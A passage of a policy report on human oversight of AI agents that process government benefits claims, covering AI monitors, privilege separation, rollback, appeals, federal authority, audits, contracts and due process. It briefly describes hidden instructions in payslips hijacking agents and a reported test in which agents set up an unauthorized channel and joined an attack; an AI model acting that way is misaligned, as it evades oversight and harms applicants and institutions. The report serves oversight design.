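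At 24,000 actions a day, a second AI model will probably have to do much of the reading. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this monitor flags 80% of the errors and 5% of the correct actions. It would send people 1,560 actions a day, or 52 hours of work for about nine reviewers. If they caught 80% of the flagged errors, the office would miss about 173 errors a day, compared with 288 in the earlier example.

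One objection to using a model as a monitor is that the monitor also needs oversight. The same incomplete file or hidden text could mislead both the agent and the monitor. A third model added to check the monitor would need oversight too.

This is a serious objection to relying on an AI monitor, but less so to having one. The office can test the monitor with planted errors, as it would test a caseworker, and compare its alerts with the errors that reviewers find in the random sample. Neither check depends on another model. Limiting the monitor to holding actions and adding cases to the queue, with no power to approve anything, also helps. Its main failure would then be missing an error. The risk is that managers take a lack of alerts as proof that all is well and cut the random sample to save money.

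### When several agents share the work

The office might split the benefits agent into several agents. At the October conference where federal officials disagreed about human oversight, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommended giving each agent only the privileges its task requires, according to MeriTalk. An intake agent could read applicants' documents, and a separate payment agent could send money without access to those documents. Instructions hidden in a payslip would then reach only the intake agent, which couldn't send money.

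This protection can fail when one agent passes work to the next. The intake agent might copy the hidden instruction into its summary, or report a false income that the payment agent accepts. Tallam proposes that authority should shrink with every handover, so that an agent acting for another could use only the permissions that everyone in the chain has. The intake agent then couldn't get around its limits by asking the payment agent for a payment. A caseworker or the office's own case system would have to start the payment. This rule stops the hidden instruction but not the false income, so the payment step still needs its own check against the wage record.

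Safin and Balta warn that an error by a subordinate agent is also harder to attribute than one in a direct human decision. If a claim is handled wrongly, the office may need to find out whether the intake agent misread the payslip, the summary left out a line or the payment agent misread the summary, so it should log every handover as well as every action.

Agents can also communicate in ways that nobody planned. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a cybersecurity test run by the AI company OpenAI, in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. Biometric Update reports that the agents set up an unauthorized channel, and that about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These agents were being tested on their ability to hack, so the case is a poor guide to how often benefits agents would misbehave, but it is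 a good reason to separate agents with network controls instead of relying on instructions to work alone.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), emergency switches and rollback may not always be effective, and making them effective may be impossible for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions. A fast agent may have sent hundreds of payments before anyone notices a problem.

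The remedy is to make more actions reversible before the agent takes them. Safin and Balta call this "write staging". The agent creates a provisional record, and a separate step makes it official. For a payment, the provisional stage could be the one-day hold.

Holding payments makes every applicant wait another day, so urgent claims would need a faster route through a caseworker. Older systems may not support provisional records, and adding a separate holding stage introduces more delay. The hold is useful only if someone checks the payments during it.

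The office may also find the switch too disruptive to use. If it has given an agent 4,000 applications a day and let its caseworkers go, stopping the agent for a five-day week leaves 20,000 applications untouched. A manager in that position will be tempted to keep a faulty agent running. The office therefore needs enough trained staff to handle the most urgent applications by hand, and it should practice doing so.

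### The appeal to a person

Some errors will get through all the other layers, and the applicant may be the only one who knows. For example, the wage database may still list a second job that she left in March. An appeal lets her tell someone who can change the result.

For that to work, the office has to tell her what the agent did and why, and let her challenge a lapsed application as well as a formal refusal. The person who hears the appeal should have the agent's full record and should not have approved the original decision.

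Appeals are a poor measure of how often the agent makes mistakes. Many people won't appeal, because they are ill, busy or convinced that the office must be right, and few will report that it paid them too much. When an appeal succeeds, the office should therefore look for similar mistakes in other cases. If the agent misread one employer's payslip, it has probably misread others from the same employer, and the office can correct those cases without waiting for each applicant to complain.

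### Who would run all this?

Most government offices aren't organized for this kind of continuous work. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) examines whether existing arrangements for overseeing digital projects would suit AI agents. It draws on a literature review and interviews with six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency.

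The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, often with the power to veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at specific points, such as the start of a project, the use of a new kind of data or a new stage of deployment. After approval, oversight largely stopped. Teams and units often had an adversarial relationship, and some officials had reduced a project's scope before showing it to a compliance unit. Only one official knew of an AI governance body with formal authority in their organization.

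This system suits agents poorly because an agent keeps making choices after approval. If every significant event required a consultation, the benefits office would have to consult the compliance unit thousands of times a day. If the office consulted only before launch, the compliance unit would never see what the agent did with real applicants. Agents also work across departments, so no single unit sees the whole process.

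Schmitz and colleagues propose moving much of the oversight to the departments that do the work, with central coordination. They would design separate tools for technical staff and subject experts, and develop the experts' screens with the officials who will use them. A caseworker might see "two employers in the wage record, one on the application", while an engineer sees a list of rejected requests. They also advise designers to assume older systems and paper processes will leave parts of the work invisible, and to send those cases to a person.

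Six interviews are a small basis for general conclusions, and the participants all came from a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated. The researchers caution against applying the results directly to other countries. But many people who have worked on government IT will recognize their description of systems that need approval before launch and get little oversight afterwards.

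They also acknowledge that their proposal would give more work to officials outside the digital units, who already had heavy workloads and often saw oversight as another burden. Caseworkers who use an agent every day may also adopt its way of assessing cases, so Schmitz and colleagues would keep some central oversight. In the benefits office, caseworkers could review the cases while a separate team planted the errors, drew the random sample and had the power to suspend the agent. The manager responsible for clearing the backlog shouldn't decide how many cases the reviewers check.

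## Who has the authority to set a binding definition?

A benefits office could build this kind of oversight system voluntarily, but other offices would not have to do the same unless someone with authority over them defined what "suitable" oversight of an agent requires. OMB, which wrote the word, is the obvious candidate, but others have some authority too. They differ considerably in whom they can bind and how easily someone else can undo their decisions.

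| Who | What they could issue | Whom it would bind | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB | An amended M-25-21, or new instructions and templates | Most executive agencies, but not intelligence agencies or national security systems | A later OMB memorandum |
| NIST | Standards and guidance | Nobody, until another official makes them mandatory | A NIST revision, or the end of the mandate |
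| Chief AI Officer Council | Shared templates and examples | Nobody | A decision by OMB, or the council's expiry in 2030 |
| An agency head | An internal directive, or a regulation for the agency's own programs | That agency | A new directive, or usually a new rulemaking |
| The President | An executive order or national security memorandum | The executive branch, within existing law | A later President's signature |
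| Congress | A statute | Whomever the statute covers | Another statute |

### OMB already has the power

The AI in Government Act of 2020 directs OMB to send agencies a memorandum on their use of AI and to update it periodically. The 2022 Advancing American AI Act adds to OMB's authority over agencies' AI. OMB issued M-25-21 under both laws.

After OMB published the draft of M-24-10 in November 2023, one commenter doubted that OMB could lawfully make agencies stop using AI that broke the rules. OMB's reply to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), cited both acts. It quoted a clause of the Advancing American AI Act that lets OMB's director address "any other issue or concern" relevant to appropriate use and to protecting privacy and government data. It also cited an older, more general power to set binding policy on how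 agencies manage information and technology.

That answer easily supports a definition of human oversight. It is slightly weaker on the commenter's point, because none of the wording OMB quoted mentions ordering an agency to switch a system off. OMB seems to base that authority on the breadth of the clause and on its general power over information policy.

Other commenters wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance. OMB declined to commit to this in advance, partly because the statutes and orders behind the memorandum did not specify such a penalty. It said it had several ways to oversee agencies. OMB would therefore decide how strictly to enforce any definition it wrote, but few agencies would want a dispute with the office that reviews their budget requests.

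OMB can also move quickly. It took about five months to turn the 2023 draft into a final memorandum, including a month of public comment that drew 208 submissions. It issued M-25-21 70 days after the executive order that prompted it. The slower process improved the text, since OMB added annual recertification of waivers in response to comments. Agencies then need time to comply, and they had a year to implement the current minimum practices.

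OMB could cover agents in a short annex without rewriting the whole memorandum. It did something similar in 2024, when it moved its lists of presumed high-risk uses into an appendix to make them easier to update. Under M-25-21, any update would require every agency to publish a new compliance plan within 180 days or state that it doesn't use AI.

A lighter option is for OMB to ask agencies who approves an agent's refusals and how often reviewers catch errors. It could add these questions to the template for those compliance plans or to the instructions for the annual AI inventory, both of which it writes. This would require agencies to disclose their oversight practices without requiring them to improve them, but an office would at least notice if no one was approving refusals.

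### How NIST's text becomes mandatory

NIST can't order the benefits office to do anything. Its security standards become compulsory because other officials attach duties to them, mainly under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA). The usual route is:

1. Under FISMA, the head of each agency must protect the agency's information systems and follow mandatory security standards.
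2. NIST drafts those standards and the Secretary of Commerce makes them mandatory. One of them requires agencies to choose security controls from NIST's catalog, SP 800-53.
3. OMB's Circular A-130, the general policy on managing federal information, requires a senior official to authorize each system before it operates.
4. That official reviews evidence that the controls work, then signs or refuses an "authorization to operate".

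OMB confirms in a footnote to M-25-21 that AI systems must go through this authorization. An agent overlay from NIST would fit into the second step, but overlays are normally optional. It would become mandatory if OMB required it for every agent, or if the agency required it for its own agents. The benefits office would then have to show, for example, that its payment system rejects a request above the agent's limit. If it couldn't, the official could refuse to sign.

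According to ExecutiveGov, Congress enacted FISMA in 2002 and amended it in 2014, so its basic arrangement has survived several changes of President. But NIST's part of the process is slow, as the agent overlays have shown.

It also covers only part of the problem. OMB states in another footnote that accepting the risk of an AI use is a separate process from authorizing the system. The benefits agent therefore needs both decisions, and a security overlay would govern only one. Some commenters on the 2023 draft wanted to fold the AI rules into FedRAMP, the program that checks the security of cloud services for the whole government. OMB replied that its guidance was mainly about how agencies use AI and how it affects their decisions, not about security controls that apply broadly. That distinction makes sense for agents, because two offices could secure an agent with the same credentials and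 still need different rules on whether a caseworker should review its refusals, depending on what it is refusing.

For urgent security matters, CISA can issue binding operational directives to civilian agencies. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that CISA used one in June 2026 to make agencies patch their riskiest software flaws first, after an executive order called for such directives earlier that month. CISA could probably order agencies to list their AI agents and make sure they can shut them off. Deciding how long a caseworker should spend on a file would stretch this cybersecurity power.

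### The Chief AI Officer Council and agency heads

OMB chairs the Chief AI Officer Council, which includes the chief AI officers of the largest agencies, the White House science office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and others OMB chooses. Under M-25-21, the council coordinates agencies' use of AI outside national security systems and develops shared templates, technical resources and examples. OMB gave it no power to set rules. The council expires on 3 April 2030 unless OMB extends it.

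Even so, the council may be the best place to draft a definition, because its members have to run the systems. If they agreed on one form for stating an agent's authority limits, vendors would fill it in and smaller agencies would probably copy it. But an agency that disliked the form could ignore it.

An agency head can go further, but only within the agency. OMB encourages agencies to develop their own practices, provided they are consistent with M-25-21. The head of the benefits agency could issue a directive next month listing which actions need a caseworker. A successor could withdraw it just as easily. An agency can also weaken its own rules by letting an official waive them, as the DHS directive does.

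A regulation would last longer. If the agency has the authority to make rules for a benefits program, it could state in the regulation that only an employee may refuse a claim. It would usually have to invite public comment before issuing the rule and again before repealing it. The process could take a year or more, but unlike M-25-21, the regulation would bind the agency in its dealings with applicants.

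### The President and the "Super Intelligence Force"

A President can give agencies new duties with short deadlines by signing an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the tasks in *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. Officials had until 2 July to prioritize the cybersecurity of military and national security systems.

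The President can also bind parts of the government that OMB can't. OMB said in 2024 that the Advancing American AI Act gave it no authority over intelligence agencies and that the executive order behind M-24-10 excluded national security systems from the memorandum. A President could use an executive order and a national security memorandum to adopt one definition for these and for the agencies and systems OMB covers. But an order can't override a statute, and the next President can revoke it. When Trump took office, he revoked the 2023 order that M-24-10 partly rested on. OMB replaced the memorandum 371 days after issuing it.

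In October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The job's formal powers are unclear. Clayton could propose a definition and press OMB to adopt it, but he couldn't impose one unless a statute or presidential order gave him authority over agencies' own use of AI.

The pressure on the administration so far concerns model safety rather than human oversight. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports on a letter in which Senators Cantwell, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, call for mandatory federal safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models can escape their restricted environments. Better testing would help the benefits office choose a model, but the office would still have to decide what its caseworkers review.

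### The proposed definition of super intelligence

Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, had until 28 November 2026 to propose the statutory definition of super intelligence that the September order called for. No public report confirms that he submitted it, so nobody outside the government can say whether it mentions autonomy.

For now, the term "super intelligence" keeps an existing statutory definition of AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarizes it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have defined. This definition is broad enough to cover the benefits agent, but it doesn't distinguish software that advises from software that acts.

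M-25-21 uses a definition from a 2018 law that includes systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". According to MeriTalk, the proposal must include an assessment of whether the new wording should modify or replace existing definitions and which other statutes would need to change. If Congress replaced the 2018 definition, the range of systems that fall under OMB's rules could change. For instance, a definition limited to the most powerful models might leave out a less powerful agent that processes claims.

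Pending legislation could make the terminology confusing. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes matching House and Senate bills that would ban "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The bills would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to oversee advanced development. Under the President's order, federal agencies already use "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI. A definition of the technology determines which systems the rules cover, but Congress or OMB would still have to write rules for how people should supervise those systems.

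### What Congress has before it

Only Congress could bind the agencies outside OMB's reach, give applicants a new right to a human decision and set statutory penalties. The most relevant pending bill is the AI INSIGHT Act, which Representative Matt Van Epps, a Republican, introduced in November 2026. It would set security rules for AI agents on federal civilian systems, with guidance and technical help from CISA. According to ExecutiveGov, Van Epps says the bill would let agencies find the agents on their networks, minimize their access, monitor them and stop them when necessary.

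The bill would give legal backing to much of what NIST recommends. But it is a security bill, and Van Epps presents agents mainly as new targets for attackers. Like NIST's tenets, it wouldn't catch an agent that wrongly refused a claim while staying within its permitted access.

A companion bill would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026), which also covers the proposed safeguards for agents. The board could recommend changes but not require them. Another bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese-developed open-weight models, which are released for others to run, off government devices, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It would restrict which models agencies may use without setting rules for how people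 supervise them.

All these bills expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and the new Congress will have different priorities. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That gives them control of the committees, but most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. A law on agent oversight would therefore need Republican support, and probably Trump's signature.

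Much of the Democrats' attention is on AI companies. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they plan to investigate these companies and push for new rules after models carried out hacks during testing, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* quotes a Democratic committee aide who expects efforts to reverse staff cuts and hire cybersecurity specialists faster. But Lau and colleagues also list agencies' own use of AI surveillance tools among the planned subjects of oversight. Hearings on those tools could expose weak human review, even if no bill followed.

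Nick Marinos, who oversees IT and cybersecurity work at Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has suggested that lawmakers revisit FISMA in 2027 to address new technology. He also noted that Congress still hasn't updated federal cybersecurity law to reflect the White House cyber office it created in 2021, ExecutiveGov reports. A revised FISMA could require every agent to have an owner, a reliable log and a tested shut-off. Rules on who decides a benefits claim would fit better in the AI in Government Act, since a wrong decision isn't normally a security failure.

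### One definition or one for each agency?

The best argument for a central definition is that people have the same stake in a correct decision whichever agency makes it. Someone who applies for disability benefits and housing help on the same day shouldn't get a careful review at one office and a cursory one at the other because two managers read "suitable" differently. Agencies that want to use an agent also have a reason to set an easy standard. A common rule also saves work. Commenters on the 2023 draft told OMB that standard requirements would let vendors document compliance once for all agencies and leave more resources for the uses that affect rights and safety.

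The strongest case for letting agencies set their own definitions is that the oversight needed depends on the work. A caseworker can hold a payment for a day, but an air traffic system may have to act within seconds. The laws governing each program also differ on who may decide and what notice people receive. OMB gave similar reasons in 2024 for rejecting both a complete list of risky uses and a single requirement for notifying people. An agency can also correct its own bad rule without waiting for the rest of the government.

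There is also a case for letting agencies set the definition, because a central rule can disappear everywhere at once, as the duty to list decisions that need a person did in 2025. If ten agencies had put such lists in their own directives, some would probably have survived.

The two approaches can be combined. Langevin suggests something similar when she asks for a consistent procedure but leaves agencies room to assess their own risks. OMB could require every agency to list the actions its agent may not take alone, test its reviewers and have a person decide every refusal of benefits. Each agency could then set the payment amount that triggers approval and decide what its reviewers need to know. M-25-21 already allows for this division, because OMB calls the minimum practices "an initial baseline" and encourages agencies to add to them.

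The waiver is the weak point, because an agency that can set its own thresholds and also waive the central duties has nearly as much freedom as it does now. OMB would do better to let agencies choose their thresholds freely but not let them waive the duties to make a list and test reviewers. Neither duty would stop an agency from doing urgent work.

### The quickest route and the most durable one

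OMB looks like the quickest route to a rule that covers most of the government. It has the legal power to issue one, can build on the 2024 duty, and doesn't need anyone's vote. An agency head could act sooner, but only for one agency. A President could sign an order in a day, but would probably leave the details to OMB, as Trump did with America.gov.

It is less certain whether OMB wants to act. It wrote M-25-21 largely to remove requirements, and The National Law Review reads the September orders as a sign that the administration prefers flexibility to new mandates. OMB's instructions for America.gov, due on 28 December 2026, will be an early indication. If OMB explains there when a person must review what the site's AI does, it could extend that approach to other agents.

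A statute would last longest, because repealing it takes both chambers and usually the President. The AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act require OMB to write rules but leave most of the substance to its director. Both laws remained in force while OMB dropped the 2024 duty to list the decisions that need a person. To prevent another reversal, Congress would have to write the duty itself into the statute.

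Congress should probably leave the details out of the statute. A law that required someone to click to approve every action would be hard to change once evidence showed that people click without reading. Congress could instead require each agency to list what its AI agents may not do alone, name who is responsible and test its reviewers, and let OMB update the methods.

OMB could issue a rule first and let Congress adopt what works. The SECURE IT Act, one of the November bills, is a small example of that approach. It would write into law DHS's existing job of overseeing security risks in the IT sector, according to ExecutiveGov. An OMB rule on agents could follow the same path if it stayed in force long enough for agencies to learn which parts of it caught errors.

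## How could audits, contracts and court cases give the standard content?

Even if OMB never defines "suitable" oversight, other people will have to decide what it means in practice. An auditor may have to judge whether the benefits office provides it. A contracting officer has to tell vendors what to build, and a judge may have to decide whether the office treated an applicant fairly. Enough of these decisions could unintentionally create a standard.

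*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, uses the term "intermediate instruments" for the tools that turn high-level principles into structures and procedures people can act on. Contract clauses and audit criteria seem to fit that description. Court decisions are less predictable, because a judge normally settles only the dispute the parties bring.

### What auditors have found

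GAO audits agencies for Congress, and inspectors general do similar work inside individual agencies. Both can examine an AI agent before it harms anyone, but they need criteria to judge it against. GAO's 2021 AI accountability framework is a start. It includes procedures for human supervision among the practices auditors should look for, but it doesn't specify how many errors those supervisors should catch.

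GAO has at least once examined the people who review AI output. In a 2023 report on facial recognition, it found that seven law enforcement agencies had begun using commercial services without requiring staff to be trained in the technology. The agencies with records had run about 60,000 searches without such a requirement. An auditor can check for training by counting certificates, but it would have been harder to show that the staff were bad at judging matches.

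An auditor can measure projects against a loose policy, as GAO did in an October 2026 report on the Pentagon. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

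Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But it is a problem when an official doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system, however the tenets are interpreted. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets were "a memo", not a department instruction. GAO still measured projects against them and reported the gaps. Doing the same with M-25-21 should be easier because agencies have to follow it.

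A GAO recommendation isn't an order either, but the head of the agency must tell Congress within 180 days what the agency has done about it. GAO then lists it publicly as open until the agency acts. Agencies must also report on open recommendations in their annual budget requests, so an agency that refuses has to keep explaining why. Other agencies read GAO's reports to find out what an auditor is likely to ask them.

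For example, GAO might find that one benefits agency tests its reviewers by planting known errors and that four others don't. It could recommend the practice to the four. In the next audit, an agency without such a test would need a good reason for not having one.

The Pentagon report also shows the limits of this process. GAO recommended that the department clarify the responsibilities and meeting schedule of the office in charge and address its staff shortage. The office had authority to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. Both recommendations are sensible, but neither defines adequate monitoring. Auditors find it easier to recommend that an agency assign a task than to specify how well staff must do it.

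GAO can also audit OMB, which writes the rules. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that a panel of experts consulted by GAO identified ten privacy challenges of using AI, and that OMB's guidance fully addressed two and partly addressed the other eight. GAO recommended that OMB issue more guidance on several subjects, including how to evaluate and audit AI models. GAO could review the oversight clause in the same way, and would probably find at least as many gaps.

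Inspectors general have the advantage of being close to the work. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had issued AI guidance and appointed a chief AI officer but needed to do more to govern how its offices used AI, and made 20 recommendations. A benefits agency's inspector general could go further by pulling 200 approvals, checking each against the wage record and counting the mistakes that caseworkers missed.

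### From a policy phrase to a contract term

Contracts can take effect sooner than audits because an agency writes them before it uses the product. In 2020, a few months after adopting ethical principles for AI, the Pentagon wrote some of them into the request for proposals that led to an $800 million order, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Begins Embedding AI Ethics Principles in RFPs*.

The administration's policy on "unbiased AI" is a more complete example. It went from a presidential order to standard contract language in 15 months:

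1. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".
2. In December, OMB issued M-26-04, which requires agencies to put terms on both principles into every new solicitation for a language model. They should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them.
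3. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May the Energy Department sent its buyers a letter implementing the memorandum from OMB.
4. On 20 October the Pentagon issued three templates. As The Vanguard USA (2026) describes them, one helps a program choose its transparency requirements, one tells vendors what documents to provide, and one contains language for the contract itself.

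To apply the principles, M-26-04 requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, a model or system card describing the product and its known risks, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. If agencies need more information, they can ask about training, hidden instructions to the model, the results of bias tests, and any controls that a reseller has added.

OMB also advises agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment". A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can then lose the contract for default. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the Pentagon's guidance gives a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation. Officials may tailor the wording to each purchase.

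An agency could treat human oversight in the same way. The right-hand column is a suggestion, not an existing policy.

| Stage | "Unbiased AI" | Possible terms for the benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Suitable human oversight |
| Documents | Use policy, model or system card, user guides | A list of every action the agent can take, sample logs and instructions for stopping it |
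| Evidence | Bias test results, if the agency asks | Results showing how many planted errors caseworkers catch on the vendor's screen |
| Response to a fault | 15 business days at the Pentagon | One day if the fault affects payments |
| Sanction | Termination for default | Termination for default |

After 15 months under this precedent, officials know which documents to collect and how long a vendor has to reply, but the meaning of "neutral" is about as open to dispute as before. Hickok (2026) criticizes OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the Pentagon's broad wording unevenly and that the wording could deter smaller companies from bidding.

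The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, replaced most references to "unbiased AI principles" in its clause on language models with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the changes reflect how unworkable the unbiased AI requirement is "both technically and contractually" (*‘Hallelujah’*).

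"Suitable oversight" could fail the same way if an agency simply pasted the phrase into a contract. But it is easier to test than neutrality, because people can agree on whether a supervisor stopped the agent within a minute, whereas they will always disagree about which answers are neutral.

### Oversight terms that already exist

M-26-04 itself does little for oversight. None of its required contract terms concerns a person reviewing or stopping a system, although OMB states that agencies will ensure human accountability by following it together with the earlier memoranda. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

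*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025), the companion to M-25-21 on purchasing, is more relevant. It requires contracts to ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses. It covers human oversight only through that requirement, so vendors are held to the same undefined term. The rule applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency extends them.

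M-25-21 covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision, but a footnote in M-25-22 paraphrases this as "the primary basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so a vendor could argue that its agent's summary was important without being primary. However, M-25-22 also says that the M-25-21 definition applies.

Its testing terms are better. Vought requires contracts to let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. When the agency runs its own tests, it must use its own data, which the vendor shouldn't be able to see. Vought also encourages agencies to require vendors to restore the previous version if an update performs badly. A benefits office could use these terms to check whether its agent still reads wage records correctly after the vendor changes the model. However, they don't cover how well caseworkers review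 the agent's work.

The GSA clause, in effect since 19 October 2026, requires the product to give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. If the system takes "agentic steps", the vendor must provide a summary of the steps it records, both on the user's screen and in an audit trail that other software can read. The vendor doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

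The first draft of GSA's AI contract clause, in March 2026, already required contractors to enable oversight by government officials, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause For Schedule Contracts* (2026). The final version also lets the government suspend the product at any time. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that in the June draft, a suspension lasted only until the vendor had fixed the problem.

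For the benefits office, this is probably the most useful federal contract language so far. It would give the caseworker a record of the agent's steps and give the office an undisputed right to stop using the product. But "commercially reasonable" is no clearer than "suitable", and it makes the vendor's costs part of the test. A vendor could offer a button that stops the whole agent and claim that a button to stop a single case would be too expensive to build.

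The records may also be less detailed than the office needs. The vendor must provide a summary of the steps it records, but that summary might omit the Social Security number in a query. GSA excluded metadata and logs from its definition of the system's "data outputs", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). So the government's ownership of its data may not extend to the agent's full logs, and an office that wants them should ask for them in the contract.

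The clause covers only GSA purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that it governs what vendors deliver, not how agencies use it. A contractor can therefore supply an excellent review screen to an office that gives each caseworker ten seconds per case. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can use immediately and withdraw just as easily. Formal rulemaking, with public comment, is due to follow.

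Contractors can also use AI under contracts that a government office never thought of as AI purchases. The U.S. Trade and Development Agency has addressed this in a contract for planning infrastructure projects. ICTworks' *USTDA Wrote the AI RFP Clause that Government Should Copy* (2026) explains that contractors may use AI for grammar or translation without asking, but need written approval before using it to produce analysis for a report. The request must name the tool and describe how people will review its output, and the agency must answer within ten business days. An office that outsources claims processing could adapt this approval requirement.

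Contracts can weaken oversight too. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, criticizes the strategy for treating testing and system authorization as obstacles that a new board can waive. The strategy also requires contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model, which the commentary says shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. An agency has to set its own limits on how it uses an AI agent if the vendor can't restrict that use.

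### How courts would review an agent's decision

No federal court appears to have ruled on how much human oversight a government AI agent needs. An applicant could still challenge an agent's decision under two older bodies of law.

The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set aside federal agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider the relevant facts and rationally explain how they connect to its choice. Courts also judge an agency on its reasons at the time, not on better ones its lawyers think of later.

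That second rule means that an office that refuses a claim in March can't rely on an explanation the model writes in June. It would need the log from March, even if the office lost the case because the log showed that the agent had used the wrong wage record. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a similar concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

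Two disputes from 2025 touched on the issue but did not resolve it. In one, Judge Sara Ellis in Chicago reviewed immigration officers' use of force. She noted in a footnote that one officer had ChatGPT write his report from a short description and some images, and said this undermined the credibility of the officers' reports. An appeals court put her order on hold for reasons unrelated to AI.

A judge in New York blocked some cancellations of humanities grants in July 2025 because they probably violated the First Amendment. The plaintiffs' later filings describe how government staff asked ChatGPT whether individual grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The July order didn't depend on how carefully anyone had checked ChatGPT's answers.

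In a better-known case, Anthropic is challenging the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. That case is about the government's treatment of a vendor. The Vanguard USA reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear it.

### The due-process test

The second body of law is the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Benefits that a person already receives count as property. The Supreme Court has not decided whether benefits someone has only applied for also count, but many lower courts have held that they do.

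The leading case is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

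Eldridge lost because the Court thought that medical files were fairly reliable evidence and that he could have a hearing afterwards and recover the missed payments. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, because people on welfare might have nothing to live on while they waited.

The test suits human oversight because it depends on what a safeguard achieves. The invented office refuses 400 claims a day and needs 11 caseworkers to review them properly. If 2% of the refusals are wrong and the caseworkers catch 80% of those, their review prevents about six wrongful refusals a day. A judge can weigh the income those six people would lose against the 11 salaries. If hurried caseworkers catch only one wrongful refusal in eight, the review prevents one a day.

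That creates an awkward incentive, because an office with poor reviewers could argue that human review isn't worth its cost. A judge should then ask whether better review or a different safeguard, such as automatically continuing payments during an appeal, would work.

Courts have trouble interpreting error rates, however. In *Mathews*, the two sides cited reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only those appealed through the later stages. The Court concluded that bare statistics rarely settle whether a procedure is fair. Results from planted errors would be more helpful because they don't depend on who chooses to appeal.

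### What happened when software decided benefits

The closest precedents are about older software. None of them concerned an AI agent, and Australia's case didn't involve AI at all.

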